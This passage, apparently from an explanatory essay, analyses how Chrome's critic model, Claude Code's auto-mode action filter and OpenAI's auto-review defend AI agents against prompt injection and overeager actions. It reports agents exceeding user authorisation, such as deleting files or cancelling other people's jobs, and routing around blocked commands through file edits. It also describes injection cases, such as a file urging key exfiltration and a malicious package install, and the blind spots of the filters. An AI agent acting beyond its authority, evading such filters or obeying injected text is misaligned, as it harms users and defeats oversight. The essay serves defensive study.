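Google adopted a similar design for a browser agent that can click, type and shop on a user's behalf. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the agent's User Alignment Critic and credits the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. The agent's planning model reads web pages and proposes the next step. The critic, a separate model built with Gemini, receives metadata about that step but no unfiltered web content, and decides whether the step serves the user's goal. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes the step and sends the planner the reason. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

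If a user asks for a T-shirt and a product review tells the agent to message a stranger, the critic can easily veto the proposed message because it has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt. The decision is harder if the shop requires an account before it will sell anything. The critic can't read the page that explains this, so it has to guess whether creating an account is part of the purchase. Parker accepts that the critic has less context but argues that its job is also simpler, since it only approves or rejects.

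Parker claims that the web can't poison the critic "directly". The qualification is needed because a proposed action can include a link or text that the planner took from a page.

A separate classifier does read the pages. It checks each one for injections while the planning model is working, and can stop the agent from acting on content flagged as deliberately targeting the model. An attacker who misleads this classifier still has to get an action past the critic, which hasn't seen the page. Parker says the classifier can't flag everything that might influence the agent.

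Chrome also has limits that don't depend on spotting an attack. The browser restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task, though a model related to the critic helps decide which sites those are. Fixed rules let the agent open a web address it generated only if the address is known and public, since an address can carry stolen data. The rules also require the user's confirmation before the agent visits banking or medical sites.

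By August 2026, the critic was part of Chrome's auto browse feature. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that it vetoes a hijacked action instantly, which is a stronger claim than Parker's. Neither reports how often the critic misses a hijacked action.

### What Claude Code's filter sees

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It used to ask permission before most commands, and users approved 93% of these requests, often without much attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a mode in which an action filter makes these decisions instead, and gives figures for the filter.

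Reading files and editing them within the project need no check. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the filter receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software strips out tool results and everything the agent wrote in prose.

Removing tool results from the filter's input is the main protection against injection. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's secret keys to an outside address for "validation". The filter doesn't receive the file, only the agent's attempt to send the keys, which the user didn't ask for. Removing the agent's prose prevents the agent itself from persuading the filter, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action.

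Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When the filter was also given the prose and the tool results, it did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested. The user's own words are therefore worth including, even though they make the filter a little more lenient.

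The missing context causes some odd mistakes. If a user never mentioned job "abc123", the filter can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's manual, describes another case, in which an agent tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable. The name may have come from the output of an earlier command. The filter can't determine what would be deleted, so it blocks the command. The agent can get past the block by writing out the folder's name.

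Anthropic has restored some of this context without showing the filter raw tool results. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks for such work and gives the filter the result. Similarly, the shop's software could report to the filter whether the parcel had arrived and whether a member of staff had approved a refund. Both facts would come from the shop's own records, so the customer couldn't write them.

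The filter also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. That makes sense if the user wrote the file, but if it came with someone else's project, a stranger's text might reach the filter as though the user had approved it.

Deciding whose words count as the user's gets harder when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the filter when the first agent hands over the task, while the filter can still compare it with the real user's request. The filter runs again when the second agent returns its results, in case something that agent read has diverted it from the task.

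A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning for the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. The probe works like an ordinary text filter, except that a false alarm adds a warning instead of blocking the text.

### Misread consent

The action filter works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. The second stage runs only if the answer is to block. The filter then processes the same material again and reasons before deciding.

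| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught and 4% of the data leaks. That is probably a good trade for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls a day, because people would soon turn off a filter that wrongly blocked one call in 12.

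The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also has little to do with injection, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an agent had gone too far by itself. In most of the misses it examined, the filter had identified the danger but took something that looked like the user's approval without checking whether it covered the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the wrapper, but every rewording did more harm than good.

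Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for actions such as cancelling jobs or deleting files, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact limits often weren't. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

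The agent made 93 of its changes by editing files within the project, which auto mode allows without a check by the filter, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. In one case the filter blocked a command to cancel somebody else's job, but the agent could get the same result by deleting the job from a file. Edits like these were more likely in the test than they would normally be, because the expected commands were sometimes unavailable and the files that controlled the jobs were inside the project.

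Still, the filter missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did judge, and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Checking file edits too wouldn't have helped much unless the filter was better at judging them. Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and real requests are usually easier to judge.

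### Anthropic's later figures

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026 and published new tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In one test, 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task were asked at some point to approve a clearly dangerous command. They refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than usual. But in this test they would have added little to the filter. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People and the filter seem to have trouble with some of the same commands, much like the pairs of model judges discussed earlier.

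Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode at first missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the filter more context, such as whether the agent was sending code to a public or private destination, and the miss rate fell to 7%. The improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic never saw, so it probably wasn't just a patch for particular examples.

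The injection test is harder to interpret. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against the same models with auto mode off, so the filter had almost nothing left to stop, and the result is weak evidence that it works. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, not against the new ones or the filter, so the test is also weak evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks.

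That test's results for the rival product are more informative about action filters. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when it ran unchecked and 5.83% when OpenAI's own filter reviewed its actions, so the filter stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated the filter, and Anthropic notes that the update could change the result.

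OpenAI's filter uses different inputs. According to the feature's manual, *Auto-review*, it sees tool outputs and the messages that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up. It should therefore be able to tell where a job's name came from, but a payload in a tool's output can reach it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it caught 99.3% of synthetic injections aimed at running outside code or stealing data, and 90.3% of overeager actions. During testing, people and automated attacks sometimes misled it into approving commands.

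It would be useful to know how much of that came from the tool outputs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters use different models, policies and test sets, so comparing their published miss rates can't show whether withholding the text is better. A fair test would run the same filter with and without the text, against attacks adapted to each version.

### Where withholding the text doesn't help

An action filter needs a trusted request to compare the action with. The shop has one when a member of staff asks for a draft reply. But when a customer types into a chat window on the shop's website, the customer is the user, and the request is the text that the shop suspects. Without that text, the filter has nothing to compare the action with. The same problem arises with jailbreaks, because the attacker writes the request. Willison's dual-model pattern also assumes that the user's input can be trusted,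 and he points out that an attacker can exploit this by persuading users to paste in text they haven't examined.

Sometimes there is no action to judge. If a hidden instruction in a CV makes a model recommend the wrong candidate, a filter that sees only the employer's request for a recommendation and the model's answer would find nothing wrong. It would need to read the CV to know that the recommendation was undeserved, and then the hidden instruction could mislead the filter too.

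Part of an action may come from the attacker even when staff requested it. A member of staff might ask the assistant to refund "the amount the customer paid". If the assistant takes the amount from the email, the filter can match the refund to the request but can't check the amount. CaMeL labels values by source, so it would mark the amount as coming from the email. Chrome's critic and Claude Code's filter have no such labels for most of their input.

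Injected text can also reach the filter through the proposed action. When the assistant drafts a reply, that reply is part of the action, and it may quote the customer's sentence about the email being harmless. An attacker has much less control by this route, since the assistant has to copy the text and the filter may see only part of the result. But withholding the original documents doesn't guarantee that the filter's input is free of injected text.

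The filter can also approve a harmful action that looks ordinary. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to install a second package, which steals data, before running the tests. The filter may be unable to distinguish this from a routine installation. Later that month he reported, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got harmful code past auto mode. According to Rehberger's account in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed and was a convenience feature with a "best-effort" classifier.

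### Is an imperfect filter worth having?

In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI is sceptical of "AI firewalling", the use of filters to sort incoming text into malicious and ordinary. In its experience, the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks swindlers play on people, and these filters don't usually catch them. Its example is an email that reads like routine office business, with a plausible reason for each step. Detecting such an email is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the facts that would expose it.

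OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a human support worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to fool the worker sometimes, so its software caps the refunds. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the transmission.

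OpenAI released its own action filter the following month, so this isn't a case against every filter model. That filter reviews only commands that would leave a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without doing much damage. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative figures, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The filter reviews the other 720 and blocks seven.

Willison has objected to calling any such measure a security fix since his 2022 post. In a June 2025 note, he rejects the common reply that no fix works every time, pointing out that parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers use them correctly.

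In August 2026, he agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every command, but noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous ones in Anthropic's own study. He wanted more independent evidence on injection, and preferred to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic and Google both defend imperfect filters as one layer among several. Anthropic writes that its filter "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable", and compares it with running an agent with no checks. It also argues that its two layers work well together, because an injection must get past the probe and then produce an action that looks acceptable to a filter that never saw the injection. Parker says Google aims to make attacks difficult and costly, using fixed rules as well as models.

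Separating accidents from attacks resolves part of the disagreement. A filter that catches 83% of an overeager agent's dangerous actions prevents most of the damage, because the agent isn't looking for the filter's weak points. Willison's argument applies to attackers, who do look for them. Hiding the payload from the action filter probably makes the two layers fail together less often, though Anthropic hasn't published a test that measures this. Both the agent and the filter may still accept an action that serves the attack if it also looks like part of the user's task.

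When Claude Code's filter blocks an action, the agent gets the refusal as feedback and usually finds another way. A false alarm therefore does little harm, so the filter can be strict. But a hijacked agent also gets another try, so auto mode goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

The shop can use both a filter and a limit on refunds. Suppose it receives 1,000 fraudulent emails asking for $500 each, and 5% get past both the assistant and the filter. The shop loses $25,000. If the refund software refuses anything over $20 without a manager's approval, the shop loses $1,000. If somebody finds a wording that works every time and shares it, the filter no longer helps. The loss is then $500,000 without the limit and $20,000 with it, or less if the software also allows each customer only one automatic refund.
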